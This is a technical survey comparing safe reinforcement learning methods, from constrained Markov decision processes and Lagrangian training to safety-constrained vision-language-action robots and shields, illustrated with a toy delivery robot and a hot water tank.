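# Building safety into a sequence-model policy, constraining its training, or correcting its actions: a comparison of safe reinforcement learning methods

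## What safety can mean for a learned policy, and where it can be placed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by scoring the results. A robot learning to walk, for example, tries different movements, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to avoid certain harms while earning its score, such as striking a person, overloading a motor or exceeding the maximum dose of a drug.

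By a "safe" delivery robot, a warehouse manager may mean one with a low average cost of damage, a small chance of any collision, or no collisions ever. These requirements have different mathematical forms, and a robot that meets one can fail another badly. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven such forms and treat choosing among them as the step before choosing an algorithm.

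### Agents, rewards and costs

In the basic loop that *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes, an *agent* acts in an *environment*. At each step the agent's *policy*, usually a neural network, maps what the agent has observed to its next action, and the environment produces a new observation and a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step served the task. If a single observation contains everything relevant about the situation, researchers call it the *state* and the set-up a Markov decision process. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the total reward in an episode is its *return*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return.

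Many algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ for every step that passes before it arrives. Murphy's illustration uses γ = 0.99, which makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to finish sooner. Discounting is mostly a convenience for rewards, but it can be a problem for harm, because the same γ gives a collision at step 500 less than one percent of the weight of a collision at the start. The formulas below leave γ out and count every step equally.

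A *cost* is a number that the environment assigns to unsafe events, separately from the reward. In Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated test tasks, a navigating robot incurs one unit of cost per step for each kind of violation it is committing, and a running robot incurs one unit for each step above a set speed. Subtracting the cost from the reward and training on the difference would require someone to guess how much reward should offset a unit of cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a fixed weighting does not guarantee that the policy stays within any particular amount of cost.

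The source of the agent's experience also matters. In *online* learning, the agent acts in the environment while it learns. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the subject of a 2020 tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the policy learns from previously recorded episodes and does not act until it is deployed. Offline training therefore carries no physical risk of its own, as Wachi and colleagues note, although the finished policy may still be dangerous. Some online algorithms aim to satisfy the safety requirement only once learning has settled down, and others aim to satisfy it from the first trial. A robot can crash in a simulator without physical damage, but training on a real warehouse floor needs a safety requirement too.

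### The constrained Markov decision process

Most of the field states its problem in one form, which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big] \le \kappa .$$

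Here π is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and κ is the budget, the largest cost allowed per episode. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over the episodes π might produce, which differ because of chance in the environment and in the policy. A problem can have several costs, such as collisions, energy and noise, each with its own budget.

For a small environment with known probabilities, the CMDP can be solved exactly by optimizing how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so finding the best ones is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. This doesn't work for a robot with cameras, because there are far too many states and the probabilities are rarely known. Exact solutions to toy cases are still useful for checking intuitions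 about large ones.

### A robot with two routes

In a toy example, a robot makes deliveries, and each delivery is one episode. The fast route earns a reward of 10, but the robot collides with something with probability 1/2. A collision gives the episode a cost of 4, and without one the cost is 0. The slow route earns a reward of 6 and always has a cost of 0.

The only decision is the fraction $p$ of deliveries that go by the fast route. The expected return is $10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$. The fast route costs 2 on average, so the expected cost is $2p$. With no safety requirement, the robot should always take the fast route and earn 10.

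With a budget of κ = 0.5, the condition $2p \le 0.5$ gives $p \le 0.25$, so the best policy takes the fast route at random 25% of the time and earns 7. Always driving fast would exceed the budget, with an expected cost of 2, while always driving slowly would use none of the budget but earn only 6. A single constraint is therefore enough to make randomizing worthwhile in this example, although Kushwaha and colleagues explain randomized policies by the need to satisfy several constraints exactly at the same time.

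The robot that earns 7 takes the fast route in a quarter of its deliveries and collides in half of those, so one delivery in eight has a collision. Each delivery with a collision has a cost of 4, eight times the budget of 0.5, and every other delivery has a cost of 0. The robot still meets the budget because the budget limits only the average cost over many deliveries.

The same thing happens in realistic tasks. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measures it with the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), defined there as the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. The delivery robot's CVaR is 4, because more than a tenth of its deliveries include a collision. The robot would have to limit the fast route to 2.5% of deliveries to lower its CVaR to 0.5, and it would then earn 6.1.

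Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25, and tested each trained policy for 100 episodes. The average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report, the average cost over all episodes was also above 25, so those policies violated the CMDP's constraint. In the ninth, policies trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a well-known method, met the constraint with an average cost of 19, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. These policies also did poorly at the task, with a return of 2.9, while three of the other algorithms reached about 25.

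### Budgets, probabilities and prohibitions

An expected-cost budget suits harm that adds up and that money or maintenance can make good, such as wear, energy use or minor scrapes. If what matters is whether an accident happens at all, the natural requirement is a bound on a probability:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(\text{the episode contains a violation}\big) \le \delta .$$

The delivery robot's collision probability is $p/2$. If the manager tolerates a collision in 5% of deliveries, the robot can take the fast route 10% of the time and earn 6.4.

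We can translate between the two requirements in this example because every collision costs the same, so a budget of κ allows a collision probability of κ/4. This isn't possible in general. Suppose collisions on the fast route were rarer and worse, happening with probability 1/10 and costing 20 each. A fast trip would still cost 2 on average, so the budget of 0.5 would still allow the fast route 25% of the time, and the robot would still earn 7. The CMDP therefore has the same solution in both cases, even though the robot would now collide in 2.5% of deliveries instead of 12.5%.

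*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robotics, where many safety specifications are naturally probabilities, such as the chance of hitting an obstacle during an episode. In its formulation, such a probability is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if any violation occurs during the episode and 0 otherwise, whereas a cumulative cost adds up the costs from each step. The two coincide if the episode ends at its first violation and that violation has a cost of 1.

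When violations can repeat, the probability of at least one unsafe step still can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of δ on the expected number also keeps the probability at or below δ. The reverse doesn't hold. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, and it can be much stricter than necessary. If a robot that hits a shelf always scrapes along it for ten steps, a budget of 0.01 forces the collision probability down to 0.1%. When the requirement is only 1%, the robot gives up reward to be ten times safer than it needs to be.

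Probability bounds can also cover rules more complicated than "do not collide". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) expresses its requirements in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. An LTL formula combines facts that are true or false at each step ("the robot is in the crossing", "the light is green") using words such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". The policy must satisfy the formula with at least a given probability.

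They restrict themselves to *safety formulas*, those for which every violation shows up after finitely many steps. "Never enter the crossing before the light has turned green" is a safety formula, because entering too early breaks the rule permanently. "Eventually deliver the parcel" is not, because however late the robot is, it might still deliver. Every safety formula has a finite automaton, a small state machine that reads the episode step by step and flags the first irreparable violation. The crossing rule needs an automaton that remembers whether the light has already changed. A cost that depends only on the robot's current position can't express that rule unless one adds the automaton's memory to the state.

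The strictest requirement is that no violation ever happens, meaning $c_t = 0$ at every step of every episode. The delivery robot must then always take the slow route, which earns 6. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) formulates this as a hard-constraint CMDP, in which each unsafe state has a cost of 1 and the total cost must remain zero.

| Requirement | Share of fast trips | Expected return | Expected cost | Deliveries with a collision |
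|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 2 | 50% |
| Expected cost at most 0.5 | 25% | 7 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Collision probability at most 5% | 10% | 6.4 | 0.2 | 5% |
| No collision ever | 0% | 6 | 0 | 0% |

Mathematically, the last row is the special case κ = 0 or δ = 0. Costs are never negative, so if their average is zero, a costly episode has probability zero. In practice, the last row requires different evidence. Trial runs can estimate an average or a probability, with an error that shrinks as the runs accumulate, but no number of cost-free runs proves that the next one will be cost-free. Proving that requires an argument about everything the environment could do, and hence a model of it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts the field into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. It says the main advantage of soft-constraint methods is that they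 need no such model, because the agent learns about safety from experience.

An intermediate requirement, easily confused with the CMDP, is that every episode must stay within the budget. This rules out the fast route when κ = 0.5, since one collision costs 4, but always allows it when κ = 4. Wachi and colleagues show that one can enforce this requirement step by step, by tracking the unspent budget and never incurring a cost larger than what remains. Anyone who specifies a budget of 0.5 should also say whether it applies to each episode or to the average, because the delivery robot would earn 6 under the first reading and 7 under the second.

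Guarantees often include a second probability, which is the probability that the guarantee itself holds. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy its method selects keeps its expected cost within the budget. Individual episodes may still exceed the budget, because the guarantee covers only the average. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' result includes both probabilities. With a chosen confidence, their learned model contains the true environment, and if it does, the chance of breaking the rule stays below a chosen bound. "99% safe" could therefore mean 99% confidence in the guarantee or a 99% chance of obeying the rule.

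The right requirement depends mostly on the consequences of a single violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where one violation is catastrophic, as with car collisions, aircraft attitude and grid voltage, but warns that they require accurate models and tolerance for cautious behaviour. It considers soft constraints adequate for exploration in simulation, preferences, and recoverable lapses such as a slight overshoot in speed. A single machine may need both. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) observes that engineers commonly treat bounds on a robot's inputs as hard and bounds on its state as soft. If one excessive torque can burn out a motor, torque needs a hard limit, even if a budget is enough for the robot's distance from the shelves.

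### Where safety can enter the system

Robotics papers usually divide methods for enforcing a safety requirement into two groups. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), for example, distinguishes methods that build safety into the policy during training from filters that modify unsafe commands during operation. Policies that take instructions have also made it practical to tell the policy about the requirement. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lists three complementary approaches for general-purpose robots: training data that show appropriate responses to risky situations, policies that follow stated safety constraints, and separate run-time filters.

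*The training objective.* Constrained training enforces the budget by changing what training optimizes or how it updates the policy. Many methods add a penalty on cost to the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and raise the multiplier for as long as the policy exceeds the budget. Constraints as Terminations responds to a violation during training by ending the episode with some probability, which would forfeit the remaining reward. Mestres and colleagues instead change the update: at each iteration, their algorithm considers only steps that satisfy a condition designed to preserve safety, and looks for the one closest to the step that would improve the task objective fastest. They have run the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone. In all these cases, the finished policy can operate alone because the safer behavior it learned is stored in its weights. For the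 delivery robot, training would shift the probability of choosing the fast route until it reached 25%.

Safety can be placed in the action channel, where a separate component checks each action the policy proposes and either passes it to the motors or replaces it. A component that works from a finite model and a formal specification is called a shield. Its counterpart for continuous systems is a safety filter, which steps in when an action would take the system out of the safe set, a set of states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. Tabbara and colleagues' filter uses a learned network to score each proposal. When the score is too low, it samples alternatives and executes the acceptable one closest to the original. The policy's weights don't have to change. Under a ban on collisions, the delivery robot's policy could keep proposing the fast route every morning, and the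 shield would substitute the slow one each time.

*The model's inputs and representation.* A sequence-model policy predicts the next action from a sequence of past states, actions and other tokens, usually with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The safety requirement can be one of those tokens, such as a number giving the cost still allowed in the episode (cost-to-go), next to the reward still wanted (return-to-go). A delivery robot with such a policy would use the same weights for every cost budget. Given 0.5, it would choose the fast route a quarter of the time, and given 0, it would always choose the slow one. The requirement can also be a written sentence. Vision-language-action models are large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, and Tabbara and colleagues describe how such a policy could learn to follow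 a written constraint from examples that pair constraints with suitable behaviour. Safety can also be represented inside the network, if its activations distinguish dangerous situations from harmless ones.

Each of these places can serve more than one kind of requirement. Shields usually enforce temporal-logic rules, but *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses automata to detect violations of such rules and converts the violations into costs for the training objective. Conversely, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enforces an ordinary expected-cost budget at the action level. At each step, it calculates how much cost the next action may incur, given the remaining budget and time and the context.

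Real systems often enforce safety in more than one place. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the policy's input state and, before the agent chooses, removes actions that would require more than that budget. The 2025 review of Lyapunov and barrier methods recommends, as a general guideline, combining soft shaping of the objective during training with a hard filter during execution.

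*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) presents CoFiT, a system for humanoid robots that builds safety into all three places. A safety filter corrects the robot's joint torques during both training and operation. The training objective penalizes proposed actions that conflict with the constraints, and it also penalizes large corrections. The policy's input includes how near the robot is to violating the most pressing constraint, how fast it is approaching violation, and which changes to the action would lead away from it. Mohnot and colleagues claim no unconditional guarantee, because their model of the robot is imperfect and the filter may relax a constraint, at a penalty, when it can't satisfy all of them at once. They therefore count the violations that occur.

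## Training a policy under a cost constraint

The most common way to train a policy under a cost constraint is the Lagrangian method, which penalizes cost and adjusts the weight of the penalty, the Lagrange multiplier λ, throughout training.

### The Lagrangian method

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy π and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected cost. The method replaces the CMDP with a single penalized objective:

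$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\kappa\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

Training then alternates between two updates.

1. *Policy update.* While λ stays fixed, λκ is a constant, so maximizing $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_t-\lambda c_t$ at each step. Any standard algorithm will do.
2. *Multiplier update.* The policy runs for some episodes, and its average cost moves the multiplier:

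$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-\kappa)\big).$$

The step size η determines how fast the multiplier reacts. The floor at zero prevents the policy from earning a bonus for doing harm.

For any λ, the maximum of $L$ is at least as high as the best return within the budget, because the penalty term never lowers the score of a policy that stays within the budget. Choosing λ to minimize that maximum gives the tightest upper bound on the best return. If the bound exceeds the best return, the difference is called the *duality gap*, and non-convex problems often have one. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that CMDPs have no gap if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the budget (Slater's condition).

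Their proof uses the visit frequencies that also make small CMDPs solvable by linear programming. If we average how often two policies visit each state and take each action there, some policy has exactly those averaged frequencies, and its return and cost are the averages of the original two. The best achievable return, plotted against the budget, is therefore a concave curve, and the right multiplier is its slope. For the delivery robot, the best return is 6 + 2κ for any budget κ up to 2, so each extra unit of allowed cost raises the best return by 2, and the right multiplier is 2.

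A budget of zero always fails Slater's condition, since no policy has a negative cost. Because the measured cost can never be below this budget, the multiplier update raises λ after every violation and never lowers it.

The theorem covers policies that can represent any mapping from states to action probabilities. For neural networks that only approximate such mappings, Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is at most proportional to the approximation error. They tested this on a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved the policy update exactly, shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step per update, and grew when they made the policy coarser. They also note that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance, which is less than the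 theorem requires. The result also depends on a fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is not zero because the transition probabilities can lie anywhere in a range.

### A multiplier that never settles

A zero gap means that the right λ gives the right *value*. It doesn't mean that training ends with the right policy, and the delivery robot shows why. Its penalized objective is

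$$L = 6+4p-\lambda\,(2p-0.5).$$

The fast route adds 4 to the return and 2 to the expected cost, so it is worth taking only when λ is below 2. Suppose that η = 0.5, each policy update finds the best response to the current λ, and λ has reached 1.90.

| λ | Best response | Expected cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | always fast | 2 | +0.75 |
| 2.65 | always slow | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2.40 | always slow | 0 | −0.25 |
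| 2.15 | always slow | 0 | −0.25 |

After the fourth update λ is back at 1.90, and the cycle repeats. The policy takes the fast route in one update out of four, so over the cycle the average cost is 0.5 and the average return is 7, as in the optimal solution. But no single policy in the cycle is optimal, because the optimal policy picks the fast route at random 25% of the time. An engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a robot that either incurs four times the budgeted cost or earns a return of 6. A smaller step size makes λ swing less, but the policy still switches between the two routes. Setting λ to its correct value of 2 doesn't help either, because every $p$ then gives the same $L$.

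Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behavior in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. The optimal policy chooses randomly between its available moves, but no fixed weighting of the objectives singles it out. They prove that the whole sequence of actions produced during the alternating updates satisfies the constraints and comes close to the optimal return, with an error proportional to the step size, but this guarantee doesn't cover any individual policy produced by those updates.

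One remedy is to save all the policies and draw one at random for each episode, which becomes impractical when each is a large network. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead propose making λ an input to the policy, training it for many values of λ, and continuing to update the multiplier after deployment, when the weights are fixed. With η = 0.5, each collision would raise the delivery robot's multiplier by 1.75, and each delivery without one would lower it by 0.25. Seven deliveries without a collision offset one with a collision, so about one delivery in eight has a collision, the same rate as under the optimal policy. The drawbacks are that the robot has to detect its own collisions after deployment and will drive slowly for a while after each one.

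### Damping, trust regions and remaining budgets

A neural network moves only a little toward the best response at each update, so $p$ and λ oscillate gradually instead of jumping. If $p$ follows the slope of $L$ in small steps, the two values circle around the solution (25% and 2) without settling on it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces these oscillations to the multiplier update, which only adds up past violations. λ keeps growing for as long as the cost exceeds the budget, so it peaks just when the cost has come back down to the budget, and then pushes the cost too low.

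Control engineers call this integral control, and they have a standard cure for it. A PID controller adds a proportional term and a derivative term:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,D\big).$$

Here Δ is the current cost minus the budget, $I$ is the running sum of Δ with a floor at zero, and $D$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary method. In the delivery example, the proportional term damps the oscillations, so a policy that moves in small steps now converges to the 25% mixture.

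Stooke and colleagues added this rule to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips each policy update to keep it small, and tested it in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. The ordinary multiplier produced oscillating or overshooting costs in most environments. Proportional control removed most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of settings. Raising $K_I$ also held the cost down, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered returns. The derivative term reduced overshoot because it responds before the cost reaches the budget. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) warns that PID control's running sum grows very quickly at the start of training if the budget is tight and the initial policy is unsafe, and replaces the sum with a weighted average.

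*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO, took a different approach and solved a small constrained problem at every update. From episodes of the current policy π, the algorithm predicts how much a nearby policy π′ would change the return ($\Delta_r$) and the cost ($\Delta_c$). It makes both predictions by reweighting the recorded actions according to how much more or less likely π′ is to take them. It then looks for

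$$\max_{\pi'}\ \Delta_r(\pi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)+\Delta_c(\pi')\le\kappa,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi')\le\delta .$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. Keeping it below δ confines the search to a *trust region*, where predictions based on the old policy's episodes are still reasonably accurate. *TRC* (2023) describes how CPO uses linear approximations for the changes in return and cost and a quadratic one for the divergence, which reduces the computation enough to make solving each update practical.

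The delivery robot's cost is a straight line in $p$. Starting from the slow route, CPO would raise $p$ to 25% and keep it there without cycling. In larger problems, a straight line only approximates the cost, and a single update can exceed the budget, though the theory bounds by how much. In a Safety Gym comparison that Stooke and colleagues cite, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

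*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) removes the constraint by adding the remaining budget to the state and reshaping the reward, so that an episode that exceeds the budget receives a large negative reward instead of the usual one. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on the resulting ordinary decision problem, and one policy can serve several budgets. The budget then applies to every episode instead of the average across episodes, so with κ = 0.5 the delivery robot should always drive slowly.

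Whether the policy learns to take the slow route depends on the size of the penalty. If half of its fast trips end in a collision, the slow route is better whenever the reward for a collision is below 2. If only one fast trip in a hundred ended in a collision, that reward would have to be below −390. Rare accidents therefore require very large penalties, which are hard to learn from because the policy seldom encounters them.

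Recent work still builds on these ideas. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from CPO's update, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends state augmentation to tasks that have no end. For large pretrained policies, however, researchers have mostly returned to the plain multiplier. It requires only the gradients that training already computes, and it works without assumptions about the robot's dynamics or the form of the state, which matters when the input is a camera image.

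### Why recorded data cause trouble

All of these methods need a value for the current policy's cost. An online learner can measure it, but an offline learner has to estimate it from other policies' episodes. The estimate usually comes from a *cost critic*, a network trained to predict how much cost will follow an action.

Errors in the estimated cost do more damage than equal errors in the estimated return. If the estimated return of both routes is too high by 0.4, the robot's choice doesn't change, because only the difference between the routes matters. But the multiplier update compares cost with a fixed budget. If the estimated cost of both routes is too high by 0.4, the condition becomes $0.4+2p\le 0.5$, so the robot takes the fast route only 5% of the time and earns 6.2 instead of 7. With an error of 0.6, even the slow route appears to exceed the budget, so the multiplier rises forever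 and the robot never takes the fast route.

Underestimating the cost is dangerous. If the recorded data include eight fast trips and only two ended in a collision, instead of the expected four, the estimated cost of the fast route is 1 instead of 2. Training then settles on 50% fast trips, with a true cost of 1, which is twice the budget. The numbers available during training would not reveal the violation, and a log with two or fewer collisions occurs about one time in seven. With six collisions in the log, the robot would take the fast route only a sixth of the time.

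Errors in the estimated cost matter more when the budget is tight, since an error of 0.5 is trivial for a budget of 25 but as large as the entire budget when the budget is 0.5. A policy trained to maximize return under an estimated cost also tends to drift toward actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The guarantee that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove assumes an unbiased estimate of the cost the current policy accumulates. Their variant without that assumption relies on choosing how long each policy runs between multiplier updates, but the policy isn't run during offline training.

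### Language models and robots

The zero point of cost is also a problem for language models. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores answers for helpfulness, a cost model scores them for harm, and a Lagrange multiplier balances the two while the language model trains. Human judgments that one answer is safer than another determine only differences in cost. Adding 10 to every cost would fit those judgments equally well but make the budget meaningless. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model therefore also learns from labels that mark individual answers as safe or unsafe, which push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji et al., 2025) extended the method to models that also take images, and reported gains of 34.2%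 in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied the plain multiplier to a vision-language-action model that had learned household robot tasks by imitation. In simulated homes, the robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The training scenes contained many hazards, such as tight corners, crowded fragile objects, knives on the edge of a table and live stovetops, and each violation incurred a cost of 1. The budget was 20% of the cost at which training converged when the model was fine-tuned for reward alone. The table gives success rates and average costs per episode.

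| Task | Reward only | Reward minus a cost penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

This robot became safer without succeeding less often, unlike the delivery robot. For the model trained on reward alone, high-cost episodes were also more likely to fail, so avoiding collisions may have helped with the task. The adaptive multiplier also achieved a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same budget. But much of the benefit came from training in scenes with hazards. With the same constrained training in simple one-room scenes without them, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell to 64.5%.

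SafeVLA met the cost limit of about 2.3 for finding an object in the ordinary test scenes. When the colors, lighting or materials were changed, the average cost rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, which is over the limit in every altered condition but still far below 12.4. The multiplier was tuned on the training scenes and cannot respond to such changes after training.

SafeVLA also needed 15 to 25 million simulated steps, with many collisions. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trial and error into a video world model, a network that predicts the camera images that would follow the robot's actions. A classifier predicts from these images whether the task is succeeding, and a second network estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. The policy attempts the task 16 times in the world model from the same starting point, and training favors attempts that beat the group's average,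 a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). SafeDojo standardizes reward and cost separately within the group, then subtracts λ times the standardized cost from the standardized reward.

The developers compared it with six alternatives on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm with obstacles in the way. All the methods started from the same model, fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. At level I, the obstacles stand near the target object. At level II, which none of the methods trained on, they stand along the arm's path.

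| Method | Level I: completed | Level I: completed without collision | Level II: completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Safety filter based on barrier functions (AEGIS) | 32.4% | 28.5% | 30.5% |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 43.3% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| World model, reward only (WMPO) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% |
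| World model, reward only (WoVR) | 50.6% | 37.6% | 44.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo leads at level I because it completed more tasks. For both SafeDojo and SafeVLA, about 83% of completed tasks were collision-free. At level II the two are practically tied. The safety filter comes from *VLSA* (2025), which objects that training like SafeVLA's makes safety a soft objective and enforces no boundary once the robot is running. There is some support for that objection, since 88% of the tasks completed with the filter were collision-free, the highest share at level I. But the model completed far fewer tasks with the filter than without it.

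SafeDojo's results are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. On one task, a starting value of 0.2 gave 58% safe completions, compared with 38% for 0.1 and 26% for 0.6. The budget is 0.2 and the step size is 0.05, so the multiplier can fall by at most 0.01 per update, and training lasts only 20 to 100 updates. A bad starting value can therefore affect much of training, so choosing it still takes some of the hand-tuning that the Lagrangian method was supposed to remove.

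SafeDojo also uses a proxy for the original constraint, limiting the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities that its own network predicts in an imagined episode. The chosen policy scored 0.101, well within the limit, but the SafeDojo paper states that this doesn't establish that the real robot meets the original constraint. On a physical arm, SafeDojo completed 70% of trials safely across five tasks, the highest rate among the methods tested, though the number of trials was small.

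In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) raise a different objection to the multiplier, which is that a single λ penalizes cost even where the robot is in no danger and can make it overly cautious. ShieldVLA instead trains a safety critic to estimate the smallest safety margin the robot would encounter if it acted as safely as possible from now on, an idea from control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Where this estimate is well above zero, the policy trains on reward alone. In all other states, it ignores reward and learns to move toward safer actions. ShieldVLA still uses a multiplier, but only to scale the safety updates in these states. The finished policy runs without a shield, despite the method's name.

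The critic needs a safety margin for every camera image, but the images have no such labels. Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model score each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was, and calibrated the scores with one safe-or-unsafe label per episode.

They tested the method in five simulated environments, counting an episode as a success only if it had no violations. On SafeVLA's own tasks, the success rate rose from SafeVLA's 59% to 68% in navigation, and from 34% to 49% in finding and picking up an object. Across the five environments, the gain averaged 13 percentage points. The cost fell by 21% to 74%, with an average of about 47%, less than the 57% reported in the paper's summary. To separate the effect of the critic from that of the gate, they also used the same critic as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty in one navigation environment. The penalized policy succeeded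 in 33% of episodes with a cost of 7.8, and the gated policy succeeded in 54% with a cost of 6.9.

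## Building a shield or a safety filter

Constrained training makes harmful actions rarer, but the trained policy can still take one. A shield or a safety filter has to look ahead to prevent this, because a robot driving too fast toward a shelf loses the ability to avoid a collision some time before it hits. Most of the work therefore comes before deployment, in calculating which actions leave a way to stay safe.

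### From a specification to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard procedure and illustrates it with a 100-liter hot water tank. Water leaves the tank at up to 1 liter per second, and enters at 1 to 2 liters per second while a valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

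1. *Write the specification.* Engineers write the rules in linear temporal logic and convert them to an automaton, which for the tank has to remember how recently the valve switched.
2. *Model the dynamics that matter for safety.* A second automaton, the *abstraction*, describes how the water level can change. It needs only the possible ranges, not their probabilities, and it leaves out the heater's energy use, which the policy will learn about from rewards. But it must cover everything the real tank can do.
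3. *Find the states from which safety is still possible.* Together, the two automata define a game in which the environment picks the change in water level and the controller picks the valve setting. An algorithm starts with every state that breaks no rule. It removes the states from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states that are left form the *winning region*, the finite counterpart of a safe set. The tank's game has 602 states, and most of them are winning.
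4. *Mask or replace.* An action is safe if it leads into the winning region whatever the environment does. A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

The shield never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Opening it at 94 would commit the tank to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 liters while nothing flows out. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 liters, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank before the valve may open again. Both thresholds follow from the rules and the flow rates, and neither is written in the specification.

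A post-posed shield suits a policy whose weights are fixed, because it doesn't require any change to the policy. The shield needs a way to choose a substitute for an unsafe action. If the policy ranks actions, the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

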